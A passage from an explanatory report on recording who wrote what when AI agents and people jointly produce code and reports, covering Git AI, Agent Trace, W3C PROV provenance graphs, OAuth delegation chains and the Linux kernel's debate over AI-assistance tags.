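| One checkpoint was out of date | A whole commit went without its note |

These bugs are understandable in a young program, and its developers now test random sequences of history-rewriting commands to catch more. But several of the errors made AI code look human-written or left it without a label, and more errors could appear whenever an agent's maker renames a tool. On very large teams, in projects with about a thousand commits an hour, developers' notes collided on the way to the server and some never arrived, so Git AI built a separate store for them.

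How much these errors matter depends on what the labels are for. Much of Git AI's case for itself concerns the return on investment from coding agents. A manager who reads that agents wrote 92% of a commit can tolerate a few wrong lines, but a reviewer who asks about line 12 needs that line to be right. The manager's use may now get more attention, since the project's website says that Git AI is part of OpenAI. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), an entry in an engineering news digest dated 13 September, reported that OpenAI had hired the founders to measure the effect of AI code and help show the value of Codex, its coding agent. Git AI's owner therefore sells one of the agents that Git AI measures.

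### Twenty lines, a formatter and Tom

Entries E6 to E8 (the second subagent's 20 lines, the formatter's pass over them and Tom's new threshold on line 12) are a small test of all of this. Suppose the formatter runs whenever someone saves the file in Mara's editor, Tom types his change in Mara's copy of the project, and Mara then commits the result.

Plain `git blame` shows only Mara, as before. Its option to ignore whitespace doesn't help, because the subagent's and the formatter's changes are in the same commit, so Git has no version from between the two.

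Under Agent Trace, a careful tool could write a record whose main part looked like this (invented, and shortened):

```
"path": "src/alerts.py",
"conversations": [{
  "url": "https://example.org/sessions/subagent-2",
  "contributor": {"type": "ai", "model_id": "provider/small-model"},
  "ranges": [
    {"start_line": 1,  "end_line": 11},
    {"start_line": 12, "end_line": 12,
     "contributor": {"type": "mixed"}},
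    {"start_line": 13, "end_line": 20}
  ]
}]
```

This is far better than 20 copies of Mara's name, since a colleague can see that an AI wrote the code, open the session and notice that line 12 has changed. The formatter doesn't appear, though, because none of the four contributor types is a tool. Cursor shows one place for it, a metadata field that names formatters applied after the code was written. That field covers the whole record, so it can't show which lines the formatter changed.

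Git AI would process the same events in order. The hook after the subagent's edit finds 20 new lines and assigns them to the subagent's session. Then the formatter runs, and no agent reports it. Applied mechanically, Git AI's basic rule would mark all 20 lines as human. But its developers said when they launched version 1.0 that they aimed to carry attribution through reformatting, and the changelog records a regression test for reformatting by several users. So the lines should stay with the subagent. If the agent had run the formatter itself as a shell command, they would stay with an agent in any case, though perhaps not the one that wrote them.

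Tom's edit counts as human because no agent reported it. Git AI's commit summary can show a separate share for mixed lines, as in its example of a commit that is 6% "you", 2% mixed and 92% AI. Mara's commit might read 95% AI and 5% mixed, since one line in 20 is mixed. "You" would mean Mara, not Tom. Git AI has a setting for machines where the person coding isn't the one in Git's configuration, but nobody is going to change it before correcting one number.

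| Method | The other 19 lines | Line 12 | Formatter | Person shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git blame` | Mara | Mara | Absent | Mara |
| Agent Trace | `ai`, with a model and a link to the session | `mixed` | At most a name in the metadata | None, so the reader takes Mara from the commit |
| Git AI | The subagent's session, if it recognises the reformatting | Mixed or human | Absent | Mara |

None of these methods finds Tom, as a commit of his own would have done.

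Leaving the formatter out is mostly right, since it made no decisions about the code. But a tool that does this by skipping whitespace changes can fail to filter out some of the formatter's edits, because formatters also split long lines, which changes the line numbers, and some reorder statements. It can also miss edits that change what the code does. In Python, indentation determines which statements belong to a condition, so moving a line four spaces to the left may change when it runs.

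### What "mixed" hides

Suppose the subagent wrote line 12 with a limit of `0.02` and Tom changed the number, so the line now reads `if error_rate > 0.05:`. The label `mixed` is accurate, but a reviewer investigating a missed alert wants to know that the subagent chose to compare an error rate with a fixed limit and that Tom chose the limit. The label would be the same if Tom had written the line and an agent had changed the number, because Agent Trace defines `mixed` to cover both cases. It would also be the same if Tom had rewritten everything except the word `if`.

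The label is even vaguer for a larger range. If a tool marked all 20 lines as one `mixed` range, the reader could not tell whether Tom had changed one digit or half the file. Splitting the range, as in the record above, is much better, though it still leaves line 12 undivided.

A line labeled `ai` can also have more than one producer. If one agent wrote the line and another changed it, `mixed` doesn't apply because no person was involved, and the contributor field has room for only one model.

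Keeping both versions of the line would solve most of this. If the record showed `0.02` from the subagent and `0.05` from Tom, each with a time, the reviewer wouldn't need the word `mixed`. The MHRA similarly asks for the earlier value of a changed figure. Git AI's checkpoints record the successive edits, since each is a difference from the one before, but the note on the commit gives line ranges without the sequence of edits.

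### Counting bytes

Another approach is to divide the line. In the system that Tran and colleagues used, software records the origin of individual bytes while developers write, and then maps those bytes onto the lines of the final version. A byte is one character in ordinary code. Each line gets a share:

AI share of a line = informative bytes from AI features ÷ all informative bytes in the line

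"Informative" seems to mean bytes whose origin the tools logged, in which case a formatter's spaces would presumably drop out.

Without its indentation, line 12 has 21 characters. If Tom deleted only the 2 and typed a 5, the AI share is 20/21, or 95%. If he selected the whole number and retyped it, he contributed four characters and the AI share is 17/21, or 81%. The code and the decision are the same in both cases, so the percentage depends partly on how he used the keyboard.

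The shares work well in bulk, which is how Tran and colleagues used them. They found that AI generated 28.99% of the code of known origin in April 2025 and 68.62% in March 2026. A system that could only mark whole changes as human or AI would have put many of them in the wrong group. When an automated checker raises a warning on a mixed line, the researchers divide it in proportion to the shares, so a warning on line 12 would count 95% against AI and 5% against people. This is a sensible way to compare rates over millions of lines, but it could be quite wrong for line 12 alone. A warning about the size of the threshold, for example, would concern only the part that Tom typed.

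Tran and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the system. AI and human features are sometimes both credited with the same bytes, and mapping early bytes onto the final version involves choices. The share also pools everything from short completions to long agent runs, so it doesn't identify the subagent or its session. It comes from a company that controls its editors, its review system and a single shared code repository, and most teams don't have that setup.

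Most lines may not need this much detail. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) tracked what 1,141 developers did with AI completions they had accepted in a code editor, using 53,614 pairs of before and after versions. Developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes, and mostly either kept the AI's code nearly whole or deleted it. In 36% of cases the developer wrote less than 5% of the final code, so a plain `ai` label loses little information there.

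The same figure means that in the other 64% the developer had added more than that. Small edits can also be important. Liang and colleagues used a language model to sort the edits, and it classed 56% of them as changes to what the code does. It classed a further 10% as adapting the code without much altering its function, for example by changing a fixed value. Tom's edit might belong in this group, although a new threshold does change when alerts fire. So the amount of text a person typed is a poor guide to how much they decided.

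These findings may not fully apply to Mara's team, because they come from completions inside an editor, and agents work differently. The researchers also started from files that probably contained edits, so their data can't be used to estimate what share of all AI code ends up mixed. Liang and colleagues cite a separate study of about 18,000 coding-agent sessions in which 34% were collaborative, which suggests that mixed code is at least common.

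### Labelling sentences and figures in a report

The same methods work on prose if the report is a text file in the project, but lines are a bad unit for it because many writers keep a whole paragraph on one line. The orchestrating agent's paragraph might contain both "4.2%" and the wrong date. When Tom rounds the percentage, the whole line changes, and a line-level tool may relabel it as mixed or human. The new label also covers the date, so a reader may think a person handled it, although Tom may never have looked at it. Putting each sentence on its own line avoids this problem.

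A bigger difference is that a person can rewrite a sentence completely without changing its claim. Someone who rewrites a line of code usually has to understand it, but a person can polish a sentence without knowing whether it is true. If Mara had turned "The errors began on 3 March" into "We first saw failures on 3 March", she would have typed nearly every byte, so any of these systems would label the sentence mostly or entirely human, even though the date came from the subagent. Agents routinely do the reverse when they tidy a person's draft, rewording sentences whose facts came from the person.

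For decades, tracked changes in word processors have attached an account name to each insertion and deletion, which is close to byte-level attribution. But an agent working under Mara's login appears as Mara, and the marks usually vanish from the text when someone accepts the changes.

For a report, then, the useful unit is the claim or the figure, and the useful label shows where its content came from as well as who worded it. For the sentence about the date, a team could write something like this (invented):

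```
Claim:   errors began on 3 March
Wording: orchestrating agent
Content: first subagent, from its reading of the logs
Checked: nobody
```

A reviewer who saw this would open the log. Writing it for every sentence would be tedious and usually pointless, but a short report like Mara's has only a few claims that anyone would act on. The content line for the "4%" would need to name all three contributors, because any of them could have made the figure wrong.

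## The view that the whole chain of delegation should be recorded

If the wrong date in Mara's report is labelled only with the first subagent's name, a reviewer may not be able to tell where the mistake came from. The orchestrating agent wrote that subagent's instructions, which may already have contained the date. If they read "confirm that the errors began on 3 March", the subagent only repeated an earlier mistake, and the reviewer would look for its source in the wrong place. The label also doesn't show which log the subagent opened or on whose behalf it was working.

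Some researchers therefore want the record to show what each entry drew on, which instruction led to it, and who was acting for whom. These links between entries form a provenance graph, which a reviewer can follow from any entry back to the person whose request started the work.

### The vocabulary of W3C PROV

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general vocabulary for such graphs years before anyone delegated work to language models. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) has three types of node:

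- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a message or a printed book.
- An activity happens over a period of time and acts on entities or with them, as when someone edits a file or runs a statistical analysis.
- An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, for an entity, or for what another agent does.

In PROV, "agent" covers people, organisations and any running software, so it is broader than the everyday "AI agent". Mara and the test runner are both agents in this sense. Most entries in a mixed record are entities.

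Seven core relations connect the nodes:

| Relation | What it connects | In the example record |
|---|---|---|
| Used | An activity to an entity it drew on | Drafting the report used E3 |
| Generated by | An entity to the activity that produced it | E3 came from the reading of the log |
| Attributed to | An entity to an agent | E1 belongs to Mara |
| Associated with | An activity to an agent that had a role in it | The first subagent read the log |
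| Informed by | An activity to an earlier one whose output it used | Drafting depended on the reading of the log |
| Derived from | An entity to an earlier entity that it was based on | The final report is based on E5 |
| Acted on behalf of | An agent to the agent it represents | The first subagent worked for the orchestrating agent |

"Informed by" links two activities when nobody needs to name the thing that passed between them. In W3C's example, paying a speeding fine is informed by the enforcement of traffic rules, and the ticket is not named.

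"Attributed to" is also a shorthand. According to W3C, it means that some unspecified activity associated with the agent generated the entity, and it is useful when the activity is unknown or irrelevant. The author field of a Git commit and the labels in Agent Trace are attributions of this kind. The argument for recording the whole chain is that the activity often matters.

The "acted on behalf of" relation keeps the person at the top of the chain in the record, because an agent that delegates work retains some responsibility for the outcome. W3C gives the example of a student who acts for a supervisor, who acts for the department chair, who acts for the university. All of them are responsible in some way, but W3C doesn't specify how much responsibility each one bears. A team with a complete graph would therefore still need a rule like the Linux kernel's to determine who is accountable for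 the work.

An association can also include a role. In one of W3C's examples, an operator has the role "loggedInUser" in an activity, and a second person has the role of designer. Since the login alone can't show who did the work, a harness could use roles to record Mara as the logged-in user and the orchestrating agent as the contributor that did it.

### Walking back from the wrong date

Written in PROV's notation, the part of the example record that concerns the date looks like this (the names are invented):

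```
wasDerivedFrom(final_report, E5)
wasGeneratedBy(E5, drafting)
wasAssociatedWith(drafting, orchestrating_agent)
used(drafting, E3)
used(drafting, E4)
wasGeneratedBy(E3, reading_log)
wasAssociatedWith(reading_log, subagent_1)
used(reading_log, service_log)
used(reading_log, prompt_1)
wasGeneratedBy(prompt_1, planning)
wasAssociatedWith(planning, orchestrating_agent)
used(planning, E1)
wasAttributedTo(E1, Mara)
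actedOnBehalfOf(subagent_1, orchestrating_agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(orchestrating_agent, Mara)
```

Suppose a colleague notices months later that the report's date is wrong. The colleague can work backwards:

1. The final report derives from E5, the orchestrating agent's draft, which already has 3 March.
2. The drafting used E3 and E4. E4 is a count of failures with no date in it, so the date probably came from E3.
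3. The first subagent produced E3 by reading the service log, and it followed a prompt.
4. The log has 30 March, so the subagent didn't get its date from there.
5. The prompt came from the planning step (E2). If it doesn't mention a date, the mistake entered in E3. If it does mention 3 March, the mistake is older.
6. The planning used E1, Mara's request, which asks why the error rate rose and gives no date.

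The colleague now knows where the wrong date first appeared. A separate question, discussed later, is whether the subagent's misreading, the orchestrating agent's failure to check it or Mara's approval counts as the cause.

The colleague can also follow the links forwards from E3 to find what else relied on it. If the orchestrating agent put the date into the second subagent's instructions, the code needs checking too, because the fix might, for example, apply only to requests after 3 March. The test tool's count wasn't derived from E3, so the colleague doesn't need to check it.

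### Where the links are too coarse

An activity can use an entity without its output depending on that entity. W3C compares this to a painter who mixes a colour and never puts it on the canvas. An output can only be derived from an entity that the activity used, but a person or program still has to establish that the entity influenced the output.

A language model receives its whole context at once, including the instructions, earlier messages and tool output. The harness can log exactly what was in the context when the orchestrating agent wrote E5, but not which of those items led to which sentence. A reader can work this out if E3 and E4 were the only inputs, but in a long session with 40 messages in the context, there would be 40 candidates.

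Recording each important claim as a separate entity would help. PROV has types of derivation for this. A quotation repeats part of another entity, a revision is a new version of one, and a primary source is something produced by an agent with direct experience of the subject. The date in the report would be a quotation from E3, the service log would be its primary source, and Tom's version of the report would be a revision of E5. But somebody has to assert these links, and if the orchestrating agent does it, they are more claims that may be wrong.

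Tom's edit is missing from the graph above because he made it by hand, outside any harness. A reader can see that the draft has "4.2%" and the final report has "4%", but no recorded activity explains the change. Because the draft survives, this record shows more than an ordinary Git history does, but it still doesn't identify Tom.

### PROV-AGENT adds prompts and model calls

PROV can describe an AI agent as running software, but it has no specific terms for prompts or models. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds these terms for scientific computing and makes an AI agent a type of PROV agent. Each tool run and each model call is an activity. A model call uses a prompt and a record of the model, including its name, provider and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. The call generates a response, which the graph attributes to the AI agent.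 If a tool's result depends on a model call, the graph links the tool run to that call with "informed by".

For E3, this would give the reviewer the prompt, the response, the smaller model's settings and the call that read the log, all linked to the steps that followed. Many harnesses already record prompts and responses, but Souza and colleagues point out that these records usually stay separate from the rest of the workflow, so nobody can see what an agent's answer affected.

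They added the new terms to Flowcept, an existing open-source system that records provenance in many kinds of workflow. Their test case was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that makes parts layer by layer while sensors collect data on each layer. A physics model predicts the effects of possible settings for the next layer, a scoring routine rates them, and an AI agent that calls GPT-4o chooses one. The choice for one layer becomes an input to the choice for the next, so one bad decision can affect thousands of layers.

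The graph supports five queries on this workflow:

- trace a decision back to the first sensor data;
- show the options and the reasoning for a particular layer;
- retrieve the prompt and response behind a surprising decision;
- find the later decisions that it influenced;
- find where faulty data originated and how far it spread.

The last is the question Mara's colleague would ask about the date.

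There is little evidence so far that this works. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still being developed, so the researchers ran their queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's. They showed that the queries can be answered, but they didn't measure how much the recording slows the work or whether it helps people find errors faster. Their first implementation stores only an ID and a name for each AI agent, although the model can hold more, such as the version of the tools' code. The printer example also has no agent that hands work to a subagent, the part of the chain Mara's team most needs.

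Recording requires some work from whoever builds the tools. With Souza and colleagues' software, a programmer adds a one-line marker above each tool's code and routes model calls through a wrapper that saves the prompt, response and settings. That is easy in a laboratory that writes its own tools, but Mara uses a harness that someone else wrote, so she depends on its maker to add the markers and the wrapper.

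### Whose account the agent uses

A graph can record that the first subagent read the log only if something distinguishes the subagent from Mara. Inside one harness this is simple, because the harness started the subagent and can give it an identifier. It is harder when the subagent connects to another system, such as the server that stores the service's logs, because that system can identify the subagent only by the credentials it presents.

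Many systems handle this through OAuth, a set of protocols that let a program access a service on a user's behalf by presenting a token, a small piece of data that specifies what the program may do. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), the internet standard RFC 8693, defines a way for programs to trade one token for another, with two possible results. Under impersonation, anyone who receives the token cannot distinguish the program from the user. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity and the token shows that it represents the user.

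If Mara's subagents use her login, they impersonate her, and the log server will record that Mara read the file. Giving each agent its own account lets the server record that the first subagent read it for Mara. Under Jones's standard, a program has to supply a token for itself as well as one for the user to get delegation. Supplying only the user's token results in impersonation, so teams that do the minimum get logs that don't distinguish the agent from the user.

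Giving agents accounts of their own is more complicated than it was for ordinary automated programs. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, contrast the two. A conventional service account runs a stable program against known resources, while an agent chooses its tools as it goes, may start other agents, and may exist for only a few minutes. They recommend a record for each agent that identifies:

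- the particular instance and the organisation that runs it;
- the person or process that authorised it;
- the tools it can use, the limits of its task and how long its permission lasts.

They also separate retiring an agent's identity from deleting it. This is essential for attribution, since a reviewer who finds an identifier in a two-year-old log must be able to look it up.

Few organisations seem to have reached this point. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible human in all their environments. Many of the other 72% may be able to trace some actions, since one untraceable environment is enough to fail this standard. Gaps arise partly because staff set up agents without telling anyone, using a shared key or their own access, and other systems then receive only the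 key.

### Passing the chain from one agent to the next

Jones's standard lets a token describe a chain of delegation through a field called `act`, for "actor". Each `act` field can contain another. After the orchestrating agent has passed part of Mara's task to the first subagent, the relevant part of the token could look like this (invented):

```
{
  "sub": "mara@example.org",
  "act": {
    "sub": "subagent-1",
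    "act": {
      "sub": "orchestrating-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The top line identifies the person on whose behalf the work is done. The outermost `act` identifies the token's current holder, and the earlier actors are nested inside it, with the earliest deepest. A log server that saved these fields with each request would record the same chain that PROV expresses with "acted on behalf of".

The standard treats the earlier actors as "informational only", so a server deciding whether to allow a request must consider only the top-level fields and the current actor. This is sensible for access control and does no harm to reviewers, who want the earlier actors' names. But since no access decision depends on those names, a mistake in them can go unnoticed for a long time. The server that issues the token also decides whether to include the chain. Tokens are short-lived (one of Jones's examples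 is valid for a minute), so the chain survives only if the receiving system copies it into a log.

The standard also doesn't explain how to keep the chain intact over several exchanges. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six sets of rules for this. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit and that has no official standing.

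Other schemes have every agent in the chain sign its own part. Surapani and colleagues describe several:

- In the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, a record captures what the person authorised at the start of the session. Each agent then adds a signed entry to a chain that only allows additions. Anyone with the issuer's public key and the session's identifier can check the chain later, without contacting a server.
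- With invocation-bound capability tokens, each agent signs its contribution to the same token that grants access. The proof that the agent had permission is therefore also a record of how it got it.
- A Biscuit token lets each agent add a block that can only narrow the permissions it received.

Narrowing is mainly a security measure, but it would also help Mara's colleague. If the orchestrating agent gave the first subagent a token that only allowed reading logs, the colleague could rule out that subagent as the source of a faulty line of code.

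These schemes need every agent in the chain to take part. Surapani and colleagues rate the capability tokens as somewhere between an idea and a prototype, with evidence only from within single organisations. A signature shows that whoever held a key passed on some authority, but it can't show that Mara wanted the particular action that followed, because a language model decided how to carry out her request. Whether someone could forge such an identity, or a harness could assign the wrong one, is part of the question of whether labels can be trusted.

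### What harnesses already log

Ordinary logs already contain much of the chain. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, organises a run as a tree of timed operations called spans. Each span has its own identifier and, unless it is the first, the identifier of the span that started it. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add fields for an agent's identifier and name, the model requested, and the model that generated the response. These models can differ when a program requests a model by its general name and the provider uses a dated version.

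If Mara's harness followed these conventions, the first subagent's span would have the orchestrating agent's span as its parent, and the call that read the log would sit below the subagent's span. This tree would show who started each step but not what each step depended on. The first subagent's work and the drafting of the report would both appear under the orchestrating agent, with nothing to show that the draft took its date from the subagent. Surapani and colleagues similarly distinguish a graph of delegation, which records who passed authority to whom, from a graph of information, which records where content came from. Tracing the wrong date back to its source requires both graphs.

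Coding agents also save transcripts of their sessions. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) shows that these contain much that Git doesn't record. He had Claude write all of the roughly 21,000 lines of a Python tool, and kept the transcripts of all 25 sessions alongside the 210 commits. By combining Git's line history with the transcripts, he could trace blocks of code back to the instruction, discovery or correction that led to them.

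In the transcripts, 14.3% of the occasions on which Claude generated code contained a real error that its own tests caught before any commit, so those errors do not appear in the Git history. Claude's statements to the developer were 94.3% accurate when it reported or verified a fact, and 79.4% accurate when it proposed a fix to the design. E3 is a reported fact, so an error in it would be one of the less common kinds. These figures come from one developer and one project.

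Someone who rebuilds a chain of delegation from transcripts can attribute entries to the wrong sender. Leith's logs contained 678 real instructions from him and 274 automatic notifications, such as messages that a background task had finished. The notifications were logged as if the user had written them, so anyone who assumed that a person wrote every "user" entry would be wrong about 29% of these 952 entries. The harness inserted the notifications itself, so it could have recorded their sender in a separate field and avoided the problem.

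His instructions also show that a link to a message may not be a precise enough answer to "who instructed it?" Of these instructions, 46% contained two or more requests, for example to commit the changes, update a to-do list and consider whether to split a large file. Mara also makes two requests in E1, one for an explanation, which the report provides, and one for a fix, which the code provides.

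### Rebuilding the graph from raw logs

If the logs hold most of the information, a team might not need to record the links while the work is going on. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, built a prototype that reconstructs them afterwards. AgentTrails reads an agent's raw log, treats each tool call as an activity and each input or output as an entity, and looks for evidence of dependence in stages:

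1. It extracts identifiers from each tool's output, such as file names, web addresses and storage IDs. If a later call mentions one of them, AgentTrails adds a link. A link can only run from an earlier call to a later one.
2. It looks for weaker similarities, such as a value, a search term or a column name that appears in one response and again in a later call. It stores these as candidates and doesn't treat them as established.
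3. A language model reviews the draft graph and the candidates and proposes changes. AgentTrails accepts a change only if it refers to existing nodes, respects the order of events and fits the graph's structure.

The three kinds of link can still be told apart in the result, so a reader can give more weight to a matching file name than to a language model's suggestion.

In Mara's record, some values would be easier to link to their sources than others. The log file's name appears in the call that opened it, so the link would be firm if an earlier step had produced or listed that file. The date "3 March" appears in the subagent's reply and again when the orchestrating agent writes the report, which makes it a good candidate for a link, although the date could have come from elsewhere in the session. The test tool reported 42 failures in 1,000 requests and the report has "4.2%". These share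 no text, so only the language model in the last stage is likely to connect them. Tom's "4%" isn't in the agent's log.

Wu and colleagues have marked 234 true links by hand in 10 logs to test their method. They call the early results promising but give no figures, and the full evaluation was unfinished when they wrote, so nobody yet knows how many links AgentTrails misses or wrongly adds. The graph also contains only activities and entities, not agents, which are PROV's third type of node. It could show that the report's date came from a particular tool result, but not that a subagent produced that result, or for whom. A team would have to add that from the harness's own records. The harness therefore has to log which agent made each call while the work is in progress, though the dependencies can perhaps be worked out later.

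### Too much to keep

The most common objection to recording the whole chain is the size of the record. According to Surapani and colleagues, a run with dozens of tool calls, several subagents and searches over thousands of documents produces a graph that takes a lot of computation to query. They mention compressing the graph, or keeping the full chain for risky actions and a summary for the rest.

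Sorting entries by risk in advance would probably have failed in Mara's case. Reading a log changes nothing, so a sensible policy would classify the first subagent's work as low-risk and keep only a summary. That summary would contain the wrong date but not the evidence against it. A policy based on where an entry ends up would do better, because E3 went into a report that people rely on, but the harness doesn't have that information when the subagent runs.

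For a small team, it seems better to keep the raw session logs, which are text and cheap to store, and build the graph only when someone has a question, since most entries will never be questioned. Query speed matters more to a company that wants to check the chain before allowing each action than to a reviewer investigating an old report, who can wait a minute.

### Chains that stop at another company's door

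If the first subagent had run on another company's service, the orchestrating agent would have sent a request and received an answer, but Mara's harness would have had no record of what happened in between. The other company might have logged everything, including a further subagent of its own, using identifiers that Mara's harness couldn't interpret.

Standards for this are still missing. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, another Internet-Draft, points out that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types or to classify those actors. Surapani and colleagues similarly conclude that methods for tracing actions work fairly well within one organisation but fail at its boundary, because each organisation verifies only its own part of the chain and nobody holds the complete record.

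This weakens the case for recording the full chain but doesn't defeat it. Mara's harness can always record the request it sent, the answer it received, the time and the name of the service. A reviewer would then know that the date came from an outside agent and what that agent had been told to do. The orchestrating agent could also ask for the evidence along with the answer, in this case the log line that shows the first error. With that line, a reader could spot "30 March" without access to the other company's records.

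### Private material in the chain

A complete chain contains things that nobody intended to publish or keep. Mara's prompts may mention colleagues or customers, and the service log that the subagent read probably includes users' addresses. Surapani and colleagues warn that such a full log is a valuable target for attackers. Mara may also ask an agent fewer basic questions if her manager can read all of them.

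One answer is to share less of the chain. Under Jones's standard, organisations should put only the minimum necessary data in a token, and may represent the user by a pseudonym. The draft by Prasad and colleagues includes versions of the chain that disclose every actor, some of them, or only the current one. Leaving out a name protects somebody but also removes a step that a reviewer might need, so a team would have to keep the full chain somewhere.

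Separating the links from the contents loses less information. W3C's worked example includes archived emails that only W3C members can open, and the graph refers to them by identifier without reproducing them. OpenTelemetry's conventions also make capturing the text of prompts and responses optional. Mara's team could let everyone see that the report's date came from the first subagent's reading of the service log, restrict the prompts and the log to a few people, and delete them after a fixed period. After that, a colleague could still learn which contributor supplied the date and what else relied on it, but not whether the mistake came from the subagent misreading the log or from its instructions.

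## Whether the model, version and prompt are worth recording

Two language models contributed to Mara's report. The orchestrating agent ran on one, and the first subagent ran on a smaller one. Her commit doesn't include either model's name. One more line could add both names, and a fuller record could also include the exact versions, the prompts and the instructions built into the harness. Linux kernel developers spent much of July 2026 arguing over whether even the model names were worth recording.

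### The kernel drops the model's name

The kernel's original trailer for AI use had the form `Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION`. On 1 July Christian Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* proposed shortening it to `Assisted-by: LLM`. Brauner, a kernel maintainer, complained that the project's history had become "a bit like a free advertising platform" for AI companies, and asked what anyone planned to do with the names. He argued in the commit message that they add "little or no useful information". He would have preferred to stop asking for disclosure altogether, but accepted that a bare "LLM" still alerts reviewers to take extra care.

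Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, replied with two reasons he remembered from earlier discussions for recording the model's name. A court might rule against a particular model on copyright, and the developers would then want to find the code it had written. Or a model might turn out to be prone to introducing certain security bugs. He wouldn't guess whether the names would ever be useful for either purpose.

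The argument about bugs goes back to July 2025, when Steven Rostedt, another maintainer, pointed out that if the same kind of bug keeps appearing in code from several people who use the same agent, developers can suspect the agent and check everything else it wrote. Dan Williams (2025) answered that kernel developers had long debugged faulty tools without recording tool versions in Git. Jakub Kicinski agreed in a message that Levin (2025) quotes, calling the information "of no proven use right now". He said that a link from each commit to the original patch email would let people look it up later.

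The comparison with older tools is weaker than it sounds, because a note made at the time is more useful for a language model than for a static checker. A developer who suspects an old version of a checker can usually install it and run it on the same code. Once a provider withdraws a commercial model, nobody outside the company can run it, and even before then the same prompt may produce different code. Mark Brown (2026) raised a better objection. He doubted that the differences reviewers were seeing came from the tools rather than the skill of the people using them. If he is right, a search by model would return a lot of good code and miss bad code that a careless user of that model wrote with other tools.

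Some maintainers had already stopped keeping the names. Kicinski had set up Git to delete the tags automatically, to keep advertising out of the networking code's history, and Brauner had been rewriting them to "LLM". Jeff Layton then proposed removing the requirement, since many people ignored it and nobody had a clear purpose for the data.

Greg Kroah-Hartman (writing as Greg KH, 2026) objected to that. He uses the tag to decide how to review a patch, and didn't mind what it contained as long as it stayed. He had written "Who cares, make up a name" about the advertising. He also said that some companies forbid their staff to name the model, so a rule that requires names can expose business information as well as promote a product. Lorenzo Stoakes (2026) agreed that the tags were useful even if incomplete. He was happy to drop the model's name but wanted contributors to say roughly how much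 of a patch an LLM had generated.

On 22 July Corbet posted Brauner's patch again and asked the Technical Advisory Board, the elected group of developers that had produced the original policy, whether there was a consensus behind it. He also asked the maintainer who strips the tags, without naming him, whether the shorter form would be enough to end the practice. Linus Torvalds merged the change on 20 August, with a note from Corbet calling it a "(hopefully) consensus change" (Linux kernel commit log, 2026). The same batch included an update to the script that checks the format of patches, after Layton (2026) noticed that it rejected the new tag. Linux 7.3, the first release with the shorter rule, came out on 18 October, according to Open Source Watch's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*.

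Contributors may still add the names of specialised analysis tools after "LLM". The example in the current Linux kernel documentation is `Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse`, which names two checkers but not the language model. Omitting only the model makes little sense as an aid to debugging, but it fits the complaint about advertising, because the checkers are open-source programs.

The kernel has lost something by no longer asking contributors to name the model, though probably not much. If a court ruled against one model, the developers would now have to look at every commit tagged "LLM". Looking up the original email, as Kicinski suggested, won't help, because the new rule doesn't ask contributors to name the model there either. But the old tags would have been a poor guide too. Corbet counted 706 tagged commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total, and doubted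 that this reflected how much people use AI. Stoakes thought even incomplete tags might help with faulty patches, and he may be right about the patches that have them.

### What the model did, in place of its name

Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested using the space to describe how the agent was used. He had taught his own agent to add a short description, and tried this on b4, a tool that kernel developers use to handle patches. The result was `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. He thought this was more informative to reviewers than a model's name, and it doesn't advertise anything. He didn't ask for it to be added to Brauner's patch, and the released rule doesn't include it.

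Brauner quotes a similar proposal from another developer, which put a comment after the tag, with examples ranging from `# translate commit message` to `# everything and I have no clue what any in here does`. In a message that Stoakes quotes, Laurent Pinchart thought that most people in the discussion cared above all about how contributors had used AI. Brauner, however, expected nobody to enforce such tag comments consistently and would have let each part of the kernel set its own rules.

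For Mara, Ryabitsev's format might give `Assisted-by: LLM [log analysis, drafting, codegen]`. A reviewer who reads "log analysis" has a reason to open the log, which contains the correct date. The model's name wouldn't give them that reason unless they knew the model was bad with dates. So for someone reviewing the work now, a description of the task seems more useful than the model's name.

People also disagree about whether such notes belong in the permanent history. Pinchart (2026) wanted them in the covering email, or below the line in a patch where Git stops reading, so that reviewers would see them but they would stay out of the history. He pointed to Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many servers. Its developers require contributors to disclose AI use but forbid trailers that credit an AI tool.

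Other projects seem to take the same view. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) studied the instruction files that popular GitHub projects write for agents. Among files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% forbid crediting an AI and 3.5% require it. Among files with rules on pull-request descriptions, 5.7% require disclosure and 1.9% forbid it. A language model did the sorting, and its categories often differed from those of the one human checker, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution, but the contrast between commit messages and pull-request descriptions is still fairly clear.

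### The case for recording more

A week after Brauner's proposal, Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering researcher, published advice that goes in nearly the opposite direction. In Spinellis (2026), *Documenting AI-generated code commits*, the recommendation is to end each AI-assisted commit message with a set of headers:

| Header | Contents | Spinellis's example |
|---|---|---|
| `AI-Tool` | The editor extension, chatbot or agent | OpenAI Codex |
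| `AI-Model` | The language model | gpt-5.5 medium |
| `AI-Task` | A summary of the prompts | Improve page layout |
| `AI-Prompt-1`, `AI-Response-1` and so on | Prompts and replies, in order | "Add a small space below the title", later "Increase the space" |
| `AI-Reasoning-1` | The model's reasoning, which people will often leave out | Left out |
| `AI-Tokens` | How much text the model processed | input=49283, output=2979 and two other counts |
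| `AI-Role` | One or more of nine roles, such as design or code review | bug-fixing, code-generation |

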